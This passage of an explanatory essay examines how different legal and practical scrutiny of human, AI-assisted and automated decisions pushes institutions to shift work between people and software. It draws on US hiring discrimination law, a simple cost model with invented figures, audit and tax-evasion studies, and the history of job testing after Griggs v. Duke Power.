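# How Unequal Scrutiny of AI and Human Decisions Shifts Work Between Them

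## Human, assisted and automated decisions, and the scrutiny each receives

Employers, lenders, hospitals and courts can now assign many of their decisions about people to a person, to software, or to both. Laws, professional rules and public opinion subject these options to different levels of scrutiny. A city may require a company to publish statistics on its hiring software but not on the managers who do the same job. A doctor owes a patient duties that a computer program does not. Such differences give an institution a reason to use the less scrutinized option, whether or not it produces better decisions. Economists call the resulting shift of work "substitution", and lawyers often call it "regulatory arbitrage" when the aim is to escape a rule.

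### Four routes for one application

A woman applies to be a warehouse supervisor, sending a résumé and a short video in which she answers set questions. A manager could review both and decide on her application. That is a decision by a person alone, and it usually involves a good deal of discretion, meaning freedom to judge a case without fixed criteria.

The company could also have software score her file first. The manager would then see "62 out of 100" beside her résumé and make the decision with the software's advice. Criminal courts offer a well-known parallel. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi describe how the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a sentencing judge to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, because it gave the judge "more complete information."

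Under a different arrangement, called software with human sign-off, the software itself outputs "reject" and the manager approves the result, perhaps along with two hundred others that morning. The manager may have studied her file or may only have clicked a button.

Software can also reject a job applicant without any human review. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a program that scans an applicant's résumé for certain terms and her video for traits such as willingness to work hard, then rejects her if she falls short.

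In practice these four routes overlap, most of all human sign-off and decisions by software alone. Crootof and colleagues define a "human in the loop" as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made together with an algorithm, deliberately including people with no real power over the result. Some laws require more. Colorado's statute on government use of facial recognition, for example, requires "meaningful human review" by people with training and the authority to alter the decision. A reviewer also needs time and information. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites the concern that a reviewer without enough time, context or skill will "rubber stamp" what the computer has prepared, and adds that people may follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility. European guidance on data protection treats a decision as solely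 automated if the person routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result.

The answer can also differ between two applicants in the same hiring round. If software picks ten candidates out of five hundred and a manager interviews those ten, the manager will feel that he chose the new supervisor, but the software rejected the other 490. Crootof and colleagues report a similar criticism of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, whose rule on solely automated decisions applies to the final step and can miss an earlier automated filter.

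### The forms that scrutiny takes

Scrutiny is anything that makes a decision-maker answer for a decision. It takes several forms, which apply unevenly to human, assisted and automated decisions.

| Form | What it means for the applicant | Where it usually falls |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Someone checks whether the company's tool selects or scores groups at different rates (a bias audit) | Software, above all where it decides alone or with sign-off; seldom a manager's own judgement |
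| Notice | The company tells her that software will assess her | Any route that uses software |
| Reasons | The company explains why it turned her down | Varies by field more than by route: US lenders must explain a refusal of credit whoever or whatever made it, while employers generally need not explain a rejection |
| Records | The company keeps scores, inputs or interview notes | All routes, though software can log every case and a manager's impression may leave no trace |
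| Liability | Someone pays compensation or a penalty for unlawful harm | The person who decided, the employer, or both; less often the software's developer |
| Blame | The public, the press or colleagues hold someone responsible | Any route, in ways that depend on the kind of failure |

Adding a person to an automated process can change who is liable for it without changing the outcome. Employers are often liable for harm their staff do on their behalf, under a rule called vicarious liability. A software developer may be less exposed to liability. If an algorithm suggests a wrong diagnosis and a physician accepts it, Crootof and colleagues expect the physician to be the likelier target of a lawsuit, though they call the law uncertain. They use Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who take the blame when a system fails. As long as liability falls on whoever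 was present, designers have a reason to keep a person in the process, even one who has no effective way to change the result.

Crootof and colleagues describe a Texas case in which teachers successfully argued that an algorithm used to rate them violated due process because they could not see how it reached its conclusions. They suggest that the challenge would have been harder to bring if an official had made the final decision.

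Blame is less predictable. According to the research review in *For Me or Against Me?*, people expect algorithms to discriminate less than humans do, and feel less outrage when algorithms discriminate anyway. The study's own participants saw unfavourable decisions as fairer when they came from AI, and reacted less negatively to them. The review in *Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior* cites similar results for sexist hiring decisions, which provoked less anger when they came from an algorithm than from human resources staff. But *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) refers to earlier work in which people blamed AI more than a human for the same error, and its own experiments found that when a human and an AI share responsibility, people shift it onto the human. These findings can all be right, because outrage at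 discrimination, blame for a mistake and the division of responsibility within a team are different measurements, but they give an employer worried about its reputation no simple answer about whether software is the safer choice.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Much of the legal scrutiny of hiring in the United States concerns discrimination, which the law divides into two kinds. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when a manager rejects an applicant because she is a woman, or a company instructs its software to lower women's scores. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms a protected group without justification, and it does not require proof of intent. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, interpreting Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination.

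Measuring impact usually starts with selection rates. If a company hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants, the selection rates are 50 percent for men and 35 percent for women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.70.

The four-fifths rule gives a first approximation of whether 0.70 is too low. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, includes the guidelines in its regulations (EEOC, 2024). Under them, enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of "adverse impact", a difference in outcomes that the employer will have to justify. The company in the example would have needed to hire 40 women to reach 0.80.

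The rule is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. If ten men and ten women apply and the company hires five men and three women, the ratio is 0.60, but hiring one more woman would have raised it to 0.80. Agencies may disregard a gap based on such small numbers. With 10,000 applicants of each sex and selection rates of 50 and 42 percent, the ratio is 0.84, which is above 0.80, but a difference of 800 hires is very unlikely to be due to chance. Agencies may still find adverse impact in that case if the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

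An employer whose practice fails the test can still defend it by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Challengers can then win if they identify an equally effective alternative with less impact and the employer refuses to adopt it. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Charlotte Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues that this inquiry suits software as well as it suited the paper tests of the 1960s. She would judge any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires.

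The guidelines also apply to any selection procedure, including a manager's interview. When software and people make successive decisions, agencies ordinarily look first at the overall result, or "bottom line," and if it is acceptable they usually take no action over the separate steps. Suppose the 50 men and 35 women had only passed a software screen, and a manager then hired 10 of those men and 9 of those women. Measured against the original applicants, the selection rates are 10 and 9 percent and the ratio is 0.90, so agencies would usually not act on the software screen, even though it fails at 0.70. This enforcement policy has exceptions, and it does not stop a rejected applicant from suing.

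### Formal and effective scrutiny

Formal scrutiny is what the rules say someone will examine or punish. Effective scrutiny is the examination and penalties that each kind of decision receives in practice, and it depends heavily on how easily anyone can detect and prove an error. Decisions by the manager and the software may therefore fall under the same rule but carry very different risks.

If one program made all 200 decisions in the earlier example, hiring 50 men and 35 women, the company would have a single procedure, and a table of its results would show the gap. If ten managers each saw ten men and ten women instead, and each hired five men and either three or four women, the totals would be the same, but the difference in any one manager's record could be due to chance. A rejected applicant who wanted to pool the records would first need to find out that they existed, then persuade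 a court that ten people's judgements amount to one practice. The guidelines partly address this problem. They say that employers should keep records of the impact of their procedures, and that where an employer has kept none, agencies may infer adverse impact if the group is also underrepresented in the job compared with the relevant labour market.

Software can escape effective scrutiny too. *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (2026) says participants described how organisations adopt symbolic measures that protect them legally without ensuring that they comply in substance. Over time, according to the report, those measures become what everyone means by accountability. For example, a company could commission an audit of its hiring tool every year and post the results on its website without ever changing the tool.

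Recent American policy shows how far the two can diverge. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a lower priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further, concluding in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions by race, and that disparate-impact liability properly reaches only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination." The EEOC then projected in its regulatory agenda that it would issue a final rule in November 2026 withdrawing its interpretive parts of the guidelines, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate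 Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

Detection may also become harder. Companies with at least 100 employees have filed annual reports on the sex and race of their workforces since 1966, and in July the commission voted 2–1 to propose ending these reports. The agency has used them to set enforcement priorities and inform some investigations (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*).

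Title VII has not changed. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the opinion does not end private lawsuits or claims under state law, so most of the formal scrutiny remains even as federal enforcement weakens for both managers and software. But where a state or city keeps a separate rule for hiring software, weaker enforcement of the general law leaves that software under comparatively more scrutiny than managers.

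### Pressure in both directions

Unequal scrutiny can shift work toward people or toward software. If the warehouse company must audit its software but not its managers, it has a reason to return the files to the managers and let them use their discretion. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models a similar problem in medicine as a game between an AI firm and a physician. The physician faces extra liability if they rely on a tool that performs unequally across groups and a disadvantaged patient gets the wrong treatment as a result. That raises the expected cost of using the tool for disadvantaged patients, so the physician may use it less for them but keep using it for everyone else. This result is theoretical and does not show that doctors have behaved this way.

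Rules that are stricter for people than for software encourage institutions to shift work to software. Crootof and colleagues cite reports that the US National Security Agency limited human review of the communications it collected, on the theory that if no person looked at them, there was no "search" under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. Whether an institution shifts work in either direction also depends on the wages, errors and delays each option involves.

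Lawmakers have treated human, assisted and automated decisions differently because of scale, opacity and novelty. A hospital can copy a cancer-diagnosis program a thousand times far more cheaply than it can train a thousand oncologists, and every copy will have the same flaws. Software can also be opaque, and Burrows warns of systems that turn away qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain. As for novelty, Crootof and colleagues, writing in 2023, knew of no law that banned people from taking part in an algorithmic decision, while over forty government policies already called for human oversight of algorithms. They attributed the absence of such bans to familiarity with human decision-makers and the relative newness of algorithmic ones. Whether any of these reasons justifies a stricter standard for software is disputed. Some opponents of a stricter standard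 make what Solove and Matsumi call the "Awful Human Argument", that people decide badly and machines can do better, which Solove and Matsumi themselves find far too optimistic.

The heavier duties on people are mostly older, and many have nothing to do with computers. For example, only certain professionals may write a prescription, and two international conventions, from 1949 and 1968, require every road vehicle to have a driver. Drafters of such rules assumed that a person would do the work, so they placed the duties on that person.

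## How a difference in scrutiny changes an institution's choice

An institution choosing between a person and software mostly weighs its own costs. Scrutiny raises those costs because the institution has to spend money complying with rules and may have to pay for its errors. A simple cost model is enough to work out when a difference in scrutiny will change the choice and whether the new choice is worse for everyone else.

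### The model

Five numbers describe a decision made on a particular route:

- **k** is the operating cost, such as wages or software fees.
- **m** is the compliance cost of audits, notices and record-keeping.
- **h** is the rate of harmful errors.
- **q** is the chance that someone detects a harmful error and proves it.
- **F** is the penalty the institution then pays, including compensation and lost business.

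The institution's cost per decision is k + m + hqF, where hqF is the expected penalty. If 2 percent of decisions are harmful errors, half of those errors come to light, and each exposed error costs the institution 1,000 dollars, the expected penalty is 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 10 dollars per decision. Formal scrutiny mostly determines m and F. Effective scrutiny can fall far short of formal scrutiny because q, the chance that a harmful error comes to light, can be low.

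Society's cost per decision is k + m + hD, where D is the harm from an error. This leaves out the penalty F, which only moves money from the institution to a victim or the state. It also leaves out detection, since an applicant who loses a job to a faulty score is harmed whether or not anyone notices the error.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models the institution's side in more detail. In its model, a firm gives a task to whichever worker, human or AI, has the lower risk-adjusted cost. The risks of AI include compliance and reputation as well as unreliability. In the basic version, the cheapest option gets the whole task, so a small change in relative costs can move all the work at once. The model covers only the firm's own costs. Adding D lets us ask whether the firm's choice is also the better one.

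### A manager who costs less because nobody checks

Suppose the warehouse company from the earlier example must audit its hiring software but not its managers. The numbers below are invented dollar amounts per decision, and F and D are both 1,000.

| | Software | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (k) | 5 | 25 |
| Compliance cost (m) | 20 | 0 |
| Harmful errors (h) | 2% | 4% |
| Chance of detection and proof (q) | 50% | 5% |
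| Expected penalty (hqF) | 10 | 2 |
| **Cost to the company** | **35** | **27** |
| Expected harm (hD) | 20 | 40 |
| **Cost to society** | **45** | **65** |

The company gives the files to the manager and saves 8 dollars on each. Harmful errors double, from 20 to 40 per thousand applicants, and the cost to society rises by 20 dollars per decision. The software makes half as many errors as the manager, but the company expects to pay five times as much for them because they are much easier to prove.

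The company would switch to the software if the software had no compliance cost, because the software would then cost 15 dollars and the manager 27. It would also switch if the chance of proving a manager's error rose to 50 percent, because the manager would then cost 45 dollars and the software 35. Smaller changes would be enough, since the company prefers software once the software's compliance cost falls below 12 dollars or the chance of proving a manager's error rises above 25 percent.

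Dropping the audit could raise the software's error rate, a risk that does not arise with better detection of managers' errors. The calculation assumes that the software would still err in only 2 percent of cases without the audit. If the rate rose above 4 percent, society would be worse off than with audited software.

### Software that costs less because its errors stay hidden

The same arithmetic can favour software that decides badly. A clinic, for example, might choose between a nurse and a chatbot to answer patients' written questions. The nurse has a licence, keeps notes and owes patients a professional duty, so half of the nurse's harmful errors come to light. Patients can rarely trace an injury to the chatbot. The numbers are again invented, and F and D are still 1,000.

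| | Chatbot | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (k) | 5 | 25 |
| Compliance cost (m) | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful errors (h) | 7% | 2% |
| Chance of detection and proof (q) | 5% | 50% |
| Expected penalty (hqF) | 3.50 | 10 |
| **Cost to the clinic** | **8.50** | **35** |
| Expected harm (hD) | 70 | 20 |
| **Cost to society** | **75** | **45** |

The clinic picks the chatbot and saves 26.50 dollars per question, while the cost to society rises by 30.

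Making scrutiny equal would not necessarily change the clinic's choice. If patients could prove only 5 percent of errors by either the nurse or the chatbot, the nurse would cost the clinic 26 dollars and the chatbot 8.50. The choice changes only if scrutiny of both is strict. If patients could prove 50 percent of either's errors, the chatbot would cost 40 dollars and the nurse 35. In the warehouse example, lax scrutiny of both would have been enough to change the choice, because the software was both cheaper to run and more accurate. The level of scrutiny can therefore matter as much as any difference in scrutiny between human and AI decisions.

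### When institutions do not switch

A difference in scrutiny does not change an institution's choice if the alternative cannot do the work. A card company that checks each payment in a fraction of a second cannot hand the job to clerks, however heavily a regulator audits its software. Switching is easy when the alternative is nearly the same process. If a rule exempts software with human sign-off, for example, an institution can qualify by having a manager click "approve", which barely changes the automated process.

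An institution may also keep the software if its operating savings exceed the added cost of scrutiny. In the warehouse example, scrutiny costs the company 30 dollars per decision with software (20 for compliance and 10 in expected penalties) and 2 dollars with the manager, a difference of 28. Software saves only 20 dollars in operating costs, so the company switches to the manager. If a manager's review cost 40 dollars instead of 25, software would save 35 dollars, and the company would keep it and pay for the audit.

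Cheaper or more accurate software does not always close such a gap. Even if the software cost nothing to run, the company would pay 30 dollars per decision, compared with 27 for the manager. Halving the software's error rate to 1 percent instead would also result in a cost of 30 dollars.

Finally, the company may find it cheaper to ignore the rule. Suppose that skipping the 20-dollar audit carries a 5 percent risk of a 100-dollar fine for each decision. The company's total cost with unaudited software would average 20 dollars, less than the cost of complying or of switching to the manager. The work then stays with the software, which nobody checks. Weak enforcement like this may help explain low compliance with New York City's audit law for hiring software. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), employers decide for themselves whether that law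 covers them.

### When unequal scrutiny is efficient

The institution's costs match society's when the expected penalty for a harmful error, qF, equals the harm, D, on every route. If detection rates differ, penalties must differ too. In the warehouse example, half of the software's errors are detected but only one in twenty of the manager's, so the right penalty would be 2,000 dollars for an error by the software and 20,000 for one by the manager. The company would then face the same costs as society, 45 dollars for the software and 65 for the manager, and would choose the software. Few legislatures would fine an employer twenty times the harm done, and many small employers could not pay such a fine, so in practice it may be easier to improve detection.

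Compliance costs can also justify different treatment. An audit is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs its cost, and the answer may differ for software and for people. Suppose an audit of one hiring program costs 20,000 dollars. That is 20 dollars per applicant if there are 1,000 applicants, but 20 cents if there are 100,000. Checking the same number of decisions by several hundred managers would require reviewing each manager's record, and each record might be too short to reveal anything, as in the earlier example of ten managers. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) note in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?* that AI decisions are easier to audit than human ones, but add that this could lead to more liability claims and deter firms from adopting AI.

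A theoretical paper by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) supports special rules for AI when testing is cheap. In their model, which covers algorithms whose harm to outsiders is very uncertain, requiring approval or testing is not enough to produce the best outcome for society. But if testing is cheap, combining mandatory testing with developers' liability for harm comes close, even if developers cannot pay for all the damage they might cause.

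A stricter rule for software can be worthwhile even if some institutions switch to human decisions to avoid it. Suppose that before the audit requirement, the warehouse software made harmful errors in 5 percent of cases and only 5 percent of those errors were discovered. It would have cost a company 7.50 dollars per decision and society 55, and every company would have used it. The requirement then changes the software's figures to those in the first table. Each decision that stays with the software now costs society 45 dollars, which is 10 less than before, and each decision that moves to a manager costs 65 dollars, which is 10 more. The rule therefore benefits society overall if more than half of the decisions stay with the software. That share would have to be higher if managers were less accurate, and could be lower if they were more accurate.

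Error rates can also improve in response to scrutiny. As the previous section described, liability can make a physician use an unequally accurate tool less for disadvantaged patients. *Algorithm Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) finds that this effect can reverse as liability rises. The developer earns a fee for each use, so heavier liability gives it a reason to invest in accuracy for those patients, or to redesign the tool so that it is equally accurate for everyone. Use of the tool then recovers. This suggests that a moderate penalty may be worse for disadvantaged patients than either a light or a heavy one.

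Luan and colleagues do not conclude that the law should simply require equal accuracy. In their model, improving accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group, so the developer often meets such a requirement largely by lowering accuracy for the advantaged group, and both groups can end up worse off. As with the invented examples above, this result depends on the assumptions. For instance, their model omits ordinary malpractice liability, which affects physicians whether or not they use AI.

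### What happens when inspectors check only part of an activity

Two studies of corruption and tax evasion, neither involving AI, provide unusually good measurements of whether people move away from what inspectors check.

For *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) ran a randomized experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government grants, typically of about $8,800. A village normally had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit, but a randomly chosen set of villages learned before construction began that an audit was certain. Once the roads were finished, engineers dug core samples to estimate the materials used, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken used this information to estimate what each road had cost and compared the estimate with what the village said it had spent. Olken also built four short test roads to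 measure how much material disappears in honest construction, so that ordinary waste would not be counted as theft.

In villages without the promised audit, an average of 27.7 percent of spending on the roads was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages with it. Olken puts the effect at about 8 percentage points, though the estimates range from about 5 to 9 depending on the method. The audits clearly reduced theft, but they did not cover who got jobs on the road. Relatives of village government members were 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on an audited project than on an unaudited one, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. These are large changes, given that only about 30 percent of all households surveyed had someone working on the project.

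Olken sees suggestive but not definitive evidence that officials facing an audit replaced some theft with nepotism. Officials could have had an honest reason to hire relatives, which is that they wanted workers they trusted. But villagers with many other social ties should also have been easier to trust, and Olken found no statistically significant increase in hiring among them. Relatives were also more likely to be in the better-paid skilled jobs.

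Almost a fifth of spending still went missing in villages where an audit was certain. The model's q helps explain why, since an audit may not produce proof of wrongdoing. The auditors reported problems in 90 percent of the villages, but most were procedural. In 38 percent, for example, officials had not followed purchasing rules properly, and in 17 percent they lacked enough receipts. Findings like these may embarrass an official but rarely support a prosecution. The size of the penalty mattered too. Olken estimates that audits cut missing spending to about 6 percent where the village head faced re-election within two years.

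Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, found a much more complete shift among Ecuadorian companies. In 2011 and 2012 the tax authority compared companies' tax returns with other records of their revenue, such as credit card sales and purchases reported by their customers. It then sent almost 8,000 notices asking companies that had reported too little revenue to file corrected returns.

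Most companies did not respond to the notice. Between 11 and 19 percent filed a corrected return, depending on the year. Some notices never arrived. The authority also could not credibly threaten companies into correcting the discrepancies it had found, because it could prosecute a company for not responding only after delivering a written notice by hand.

When the notice gave the amount that the authority had calculated, companies that raised their reported revenue did so by 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy. They also raised their reported costs, which were much harder to check, by 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue. The category they adjusted most often was "Other Administrative Costs." On these averages, a company that had left out $100,000 of revenue would add $93,000 of revenue and about $89,000 of costs, leaving only about $3,700 of extra profit to tax.

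Carrillo and colleagues compared each company's returns before and after the notice, without a randomized control group. They found that companies that received no notice rarely amended their returns. Honest mistakes could explain some of the new costs, since a company that forgot some sales might also have forgotten the related expenses. But 28 percent of the companies that received notices had originally reported no revenue, which is hard to explain as carelessness. Because the returns were for past years, the companies could change only what they reported, not their real sales or spending.

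The model's condition about substitutes may explain why the shift was nearly complete in Ecuador and only partial in Indonesia. A company in Ecuador could cut its tax bill exactly as much by reporting a false cost as by hiding the same amount of revenue, whereas a job for a cousin was worth less to an Indonesian official than cash. Carrillo and colleagues connect their result to an older economic theory that people with several tasks neglect or abuse the ones that nobody measures. They also cite a study of Philippine customs, in which enforcement against one method of avoiding duties led importers to shift to another.

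These studies have limited application to AI and human decisions. Village officials and tax evaders wanted to keep money that was not theirs, and they could move it without changing how they worked. An employer that replaces software with a manager has to reorganize its hiring, and may not be trying to escape scrutiny. Still, the studies give a reason to look closely at whatever a rule leaves unchecked.

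### How managers expect to respond to AI rules

The most direct evidence on AI comes from an experiment that asked managers about their plans. *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, final version 2024) surveyed 1,245 American managers in health care, retail and transportation, all at businesses with at least 50 employees. The survey dates from August 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT.

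The researchers randomly assigned each manager to one of five texts. A control group read about practical concerns with AI, such as bias and safety, with no mention of regulation. The other four groups read about one of the following:

- a proposed general law, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have made companies disclose their AI systems and assess their effects
- the approach of the federal agency responsible for the manager's own industry
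- existing law that already applies to AI, including the law on negligence and employment discrimination
- California's data privacy law.

Everyone then said how many of their company's business processes would use AI the following year, on a scale from zero to "ten or more." The average was 3.4.

Lee and colleagues report in their 2019 working paper that reading about the general law reduced this number by 0.55, or about 16 percent. The reminder of existing law reduced it by at least as much. Information about privacy law had a significant effect only after the researchers adjusted for a full set of company and personal characteristics, and information about the industry's own agency had no significant effect. Regulation discouraged AI adoption more in companies with revenue below $10 million, as the model would predict if small companies spread compliance costs over fewer decisions.

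The managers planned to use less AI after reading about existing negligence and discrimination law, although the law had not changed. These laws also apply to managers' own decisions, but the text mentioned them only in connection with AI. Lee and colleagues attribute the managers' response to uncertainty about how the law applies to AI. Another possible reason is that managers are used to the legal risk of human decisions and rarely think about it.

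It is less clear that a general law deters companies more than rules from a familiar agency do. The three agency texts described different levels of regulation. Health care managers read that the Food and Drug Administration would examine AI products before they went on sale, while transportation managers read about voluntary guidance and the removal of unnecessary barriers. The average effect could therefore be weak because some of the texts described mild regulation.

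All four texts about regulation made managers in the experiment attach more importance to AI safety, according to the researchers' own summary in Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*. Managers who read about the general law set aside 3 percentage points more of their AI budget for strategy. Across the texts, managers took the extra money for strategy mainly from staff training and purchases of AI products.

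None of this shows that managers would have given the work to people instead. They might have kept an older computer system, postponed the project or dropped it. The researchers state in the same summary that they measured intentions, not behaviour.

### Newer evidence on behaviour

American executives have become more aware of AI regulation since then. In a survey of 300 business leaders by the law firm Littler, 84 percent expected changes in AI policy to affect their operations, up from 42 percent a year earlier (Bloomberg Law, *AI Policy Concerns Leapfrog DEI Worries in Survey of Executives*, 2026). This does not necessarily mean that they would abandon an AI tool.

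Evidence on what organizations do is scarcer, apart from older episodes such as the fall in American job testing. *AI Laws and AI Adoption* (2025), by the US advocacy group ARI, concludes that state AI laws do not reduce public interest in generative AI and may increase it. But ARI measured interest through internet searches, and someone who searches for ChatGPT may have no say in how a company makes decisions. States where people are already keen on AI may also be more likely to pass laws about it, which could explain the result.

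Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, came closer to measuring use. They ran AI-detection tools on websites, social media posts and emails from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates for US office between 2023 and 2025. Overall, candidates in states with laws on AI election content did not use measurably less AI content than candidates elsewhere, though in federal races they used modestly less. Campaigns often failed to disclose AI content.

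These laws are a weak test of whether scrutiny shifts work to people. Nearly all target only "materially deceptive" content, and most apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election. A candidate who uses AI to write an ordinary page about road repairs faces much the same legal scrutiny as one who pays a staff member to write it, so the candidate has little legal reason to switch from AI to a person.

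## Job tests, interviews and proof: US discrimination law since 1971

Decades before AI, American employers faced a similar choice in selecting workers, between standardized tests, which score every applicant by the same rule, and a manager's impression of each applicant. In 1971 the Supreme Court made tests easier to challenge, but for years afterwards it reviewed managers' personal judgement only for intentional discrimination. This gave employers a reason to replace tests with interviews, though evidence on how many did so is limited.

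### How tests became easier to challenge

Before 1965, Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, either refused to hire black workers or kept them in low-paying jobs. On the day Title VII took effect, the company opened its better jobs to them but required a high school diploma or passing scores on two aptitude tests. One was the Wonderlic, a twelve-minute, fifty-question intelligence test, and the other covered mechanical concepts. The passing scores roughly matched those of an average high school graduate. *Griggs v. Duke Power* (O'Keefe and Vedder, 2008), a paper named after the resulting court case, reports that the company also offered to pay two-thirds of the cost of schooling for employees who lacked the credentials.

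The trial court dismissed the employees' lawsuit because it found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the employees. It held that the company's intentions did not matter, because the requirements excluded black workers at a much higher rate and nothing in the record connected the diploma or the test scores to success in the jobs.

Tests were an obvious target for this kind of claim because average scores often differ between groups. The US Employment Service, for example, used the General Aptitude Test Battery to refer job-seekers to employers. If an employer set the passing score for cognitive ability at the majority group's average, about half of that group would pass, compared with only 23 percent of black applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.46, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80.

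An employer with such a gap had to show that its test was related to the job, usually through a validation study. O'Keefe and Vedder describe three kinds. A content study checks whether the test samples the work, such as having a welder weld. A criterion study compares test scores with later performance on the job. A construct study is meant to show that the test measures an underlying trait the job requires. Federal guidelines described this last kind as a new procedure with little research behind it. In terms of the earlier cost model, *Griggs* raised both the compliance cost of a test and the chance that someone could prove it unlawful.

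An interview carried less legal risk for employers than a test. A rejected applicant could sue for intentional discrimination, but the employer then only had to produce some evidence of a legitimate reason, such as a personality clash with co-workers. The applicant had to prove this reason was a pretext. Every disparate impact case the Supreme Court decided between 1971 and 1987 concerned a fixed test or criterion, such as a written exam or a minimum height.

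Lower courts were less consistent. David Rose, who led the Justice Department's employment discrimination litigation from 1969 to 1987, reviews their decisions in *Subjective Employment Practices* (1988). In the early 1970s, some appeals courts found a violation when statistics showed a racial gap and mostly white supervisors had made the decisions at their own discretion. By the 1980s the appeals courts openly disagreed, issuing at least 23 decisions in eight years. An employer in the 1970s therefore could not be sure that an interview was legally safe, though it could usually expect the applicant to have a harder case to prove.

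### Did employers stop testing?

No consistent series of surveys covers the years before and after *Griggs*. O'Keefe and Vedder cite a survey in which the share of employers using personnel tests rose from 64 percent in 1958 to 84 percent in 1963, but they give no later figure from it. By the time the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the field in *Ability Testing* (1982), the legal risks of testing were a major concern for employers.

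Later figures come from surveys that asked different questions. *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2004) cites Bureau of National Affairs surveys on skills testing in the 1980s. *How Many U.S. Companies Use Employment Tests?*, from SIOP, the professional society for industrial psychologists, reports a 2001 survey of 1,627 human resources managers who belonged to the American Management Association.

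| Period | What the survey measured | Share of employers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Any personnel test | 64% | O'Keefe and Vedder |
| 1963 | Any personnel test | 84% | O'Keefe and Vedder |
| 1980s | Systematic skills testing, large employers only | Up to one-third | Autor and Scarborough |
| 2001 | Cognitive ability tests | 20% | SIOP |
| 2001 | Any psychological measurement | 29% | SIOP |
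| By 2008 | Any "pre-employment screen" | 65%, up from 34% in earlier years | O'Keefe and Vedder |

The 84 percent figure for 1963 covers every kind of test and the 20 percent figure for 2001 covers only one, so the difference between them doesn't show that testing collapsed. The last row shows an increase, but again for a broader category. By 2008, according to O'Keefe and Vedder, employers had moved toward personality tests and narrow tests of job skills, such as the ability to use a particular computer program. If so, employers switched to tests that are easier to defend rather than replacing tests with human judgment.

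Observers at the time reported a decline in testing. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in a September 1975 headline that employers were dropping job tests, and in 1985 three specialists in testing wrote that lawsuits had reduced the use of tests and encouraged more subjective hiring. Neither is a count of how many employers used tests. A decline could also have had causes besides the lawsuits, since the recession of the mid-1970s reduced hiring and many psychologists then doubted that a test that predicted performance at one workplace would do so at another.

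Public employment offices provide a clearer example. The US Employment Service had been adjusting scores on its aptitude test so that each applicant was compared only with others of the same racial group. Congress banned such adjustments in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Most state offices then stopped using the test for job referrals, because unadjusted scores exposed them to disparate impact claims. They did so even though, as Autor and Scarborough note, a National Academy of Sciences panel had concluded that the test was not racially biased.

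O'Keefe and Vedder suggest that private employers found another substitute, the college degree. A company that could not safely give an intelligence test could require a degree and let universities sort the candidates. They note that the earnings gap between college and high school graduates was fairly stable for two decades before 1978 and then widened sharply. They chose 1978 as the dividing line because they assumed *Griggs* took about seven years to affect the labour market.

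This thesis is contested, and O'Keefe and Vedder say they do not "prove" it. The timing fits other explanations at least as well, including global competition, which they mention, and the spread of computers, which raised demand for educated workers. *Griggs* also struck down a diploma requirement along with the tests, so a degree requirement should be open to the same challenge. O'Keefe and Vedder acknowledge this and doubt that many employers could justify their degree requirements in court. Their argument therefore depends on unequal scrutiny in practice, because an employer would gain from switching from tests to degree requirements only if applicants challenged the degree requirements less often.

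### How the Supreme Court extended the law to personal judgement

Clara Watson, a black employee of a bank in Fort Worth, Texas, applied for four promotions in 1980 and 1981, and white candidates got all four. The bank had about 80 employees and no precise criteria for promotion, so supervisors, all of them white, relied on their own judgement. One supervisor testified that "fifty or a hundred things" might affect such a decision.

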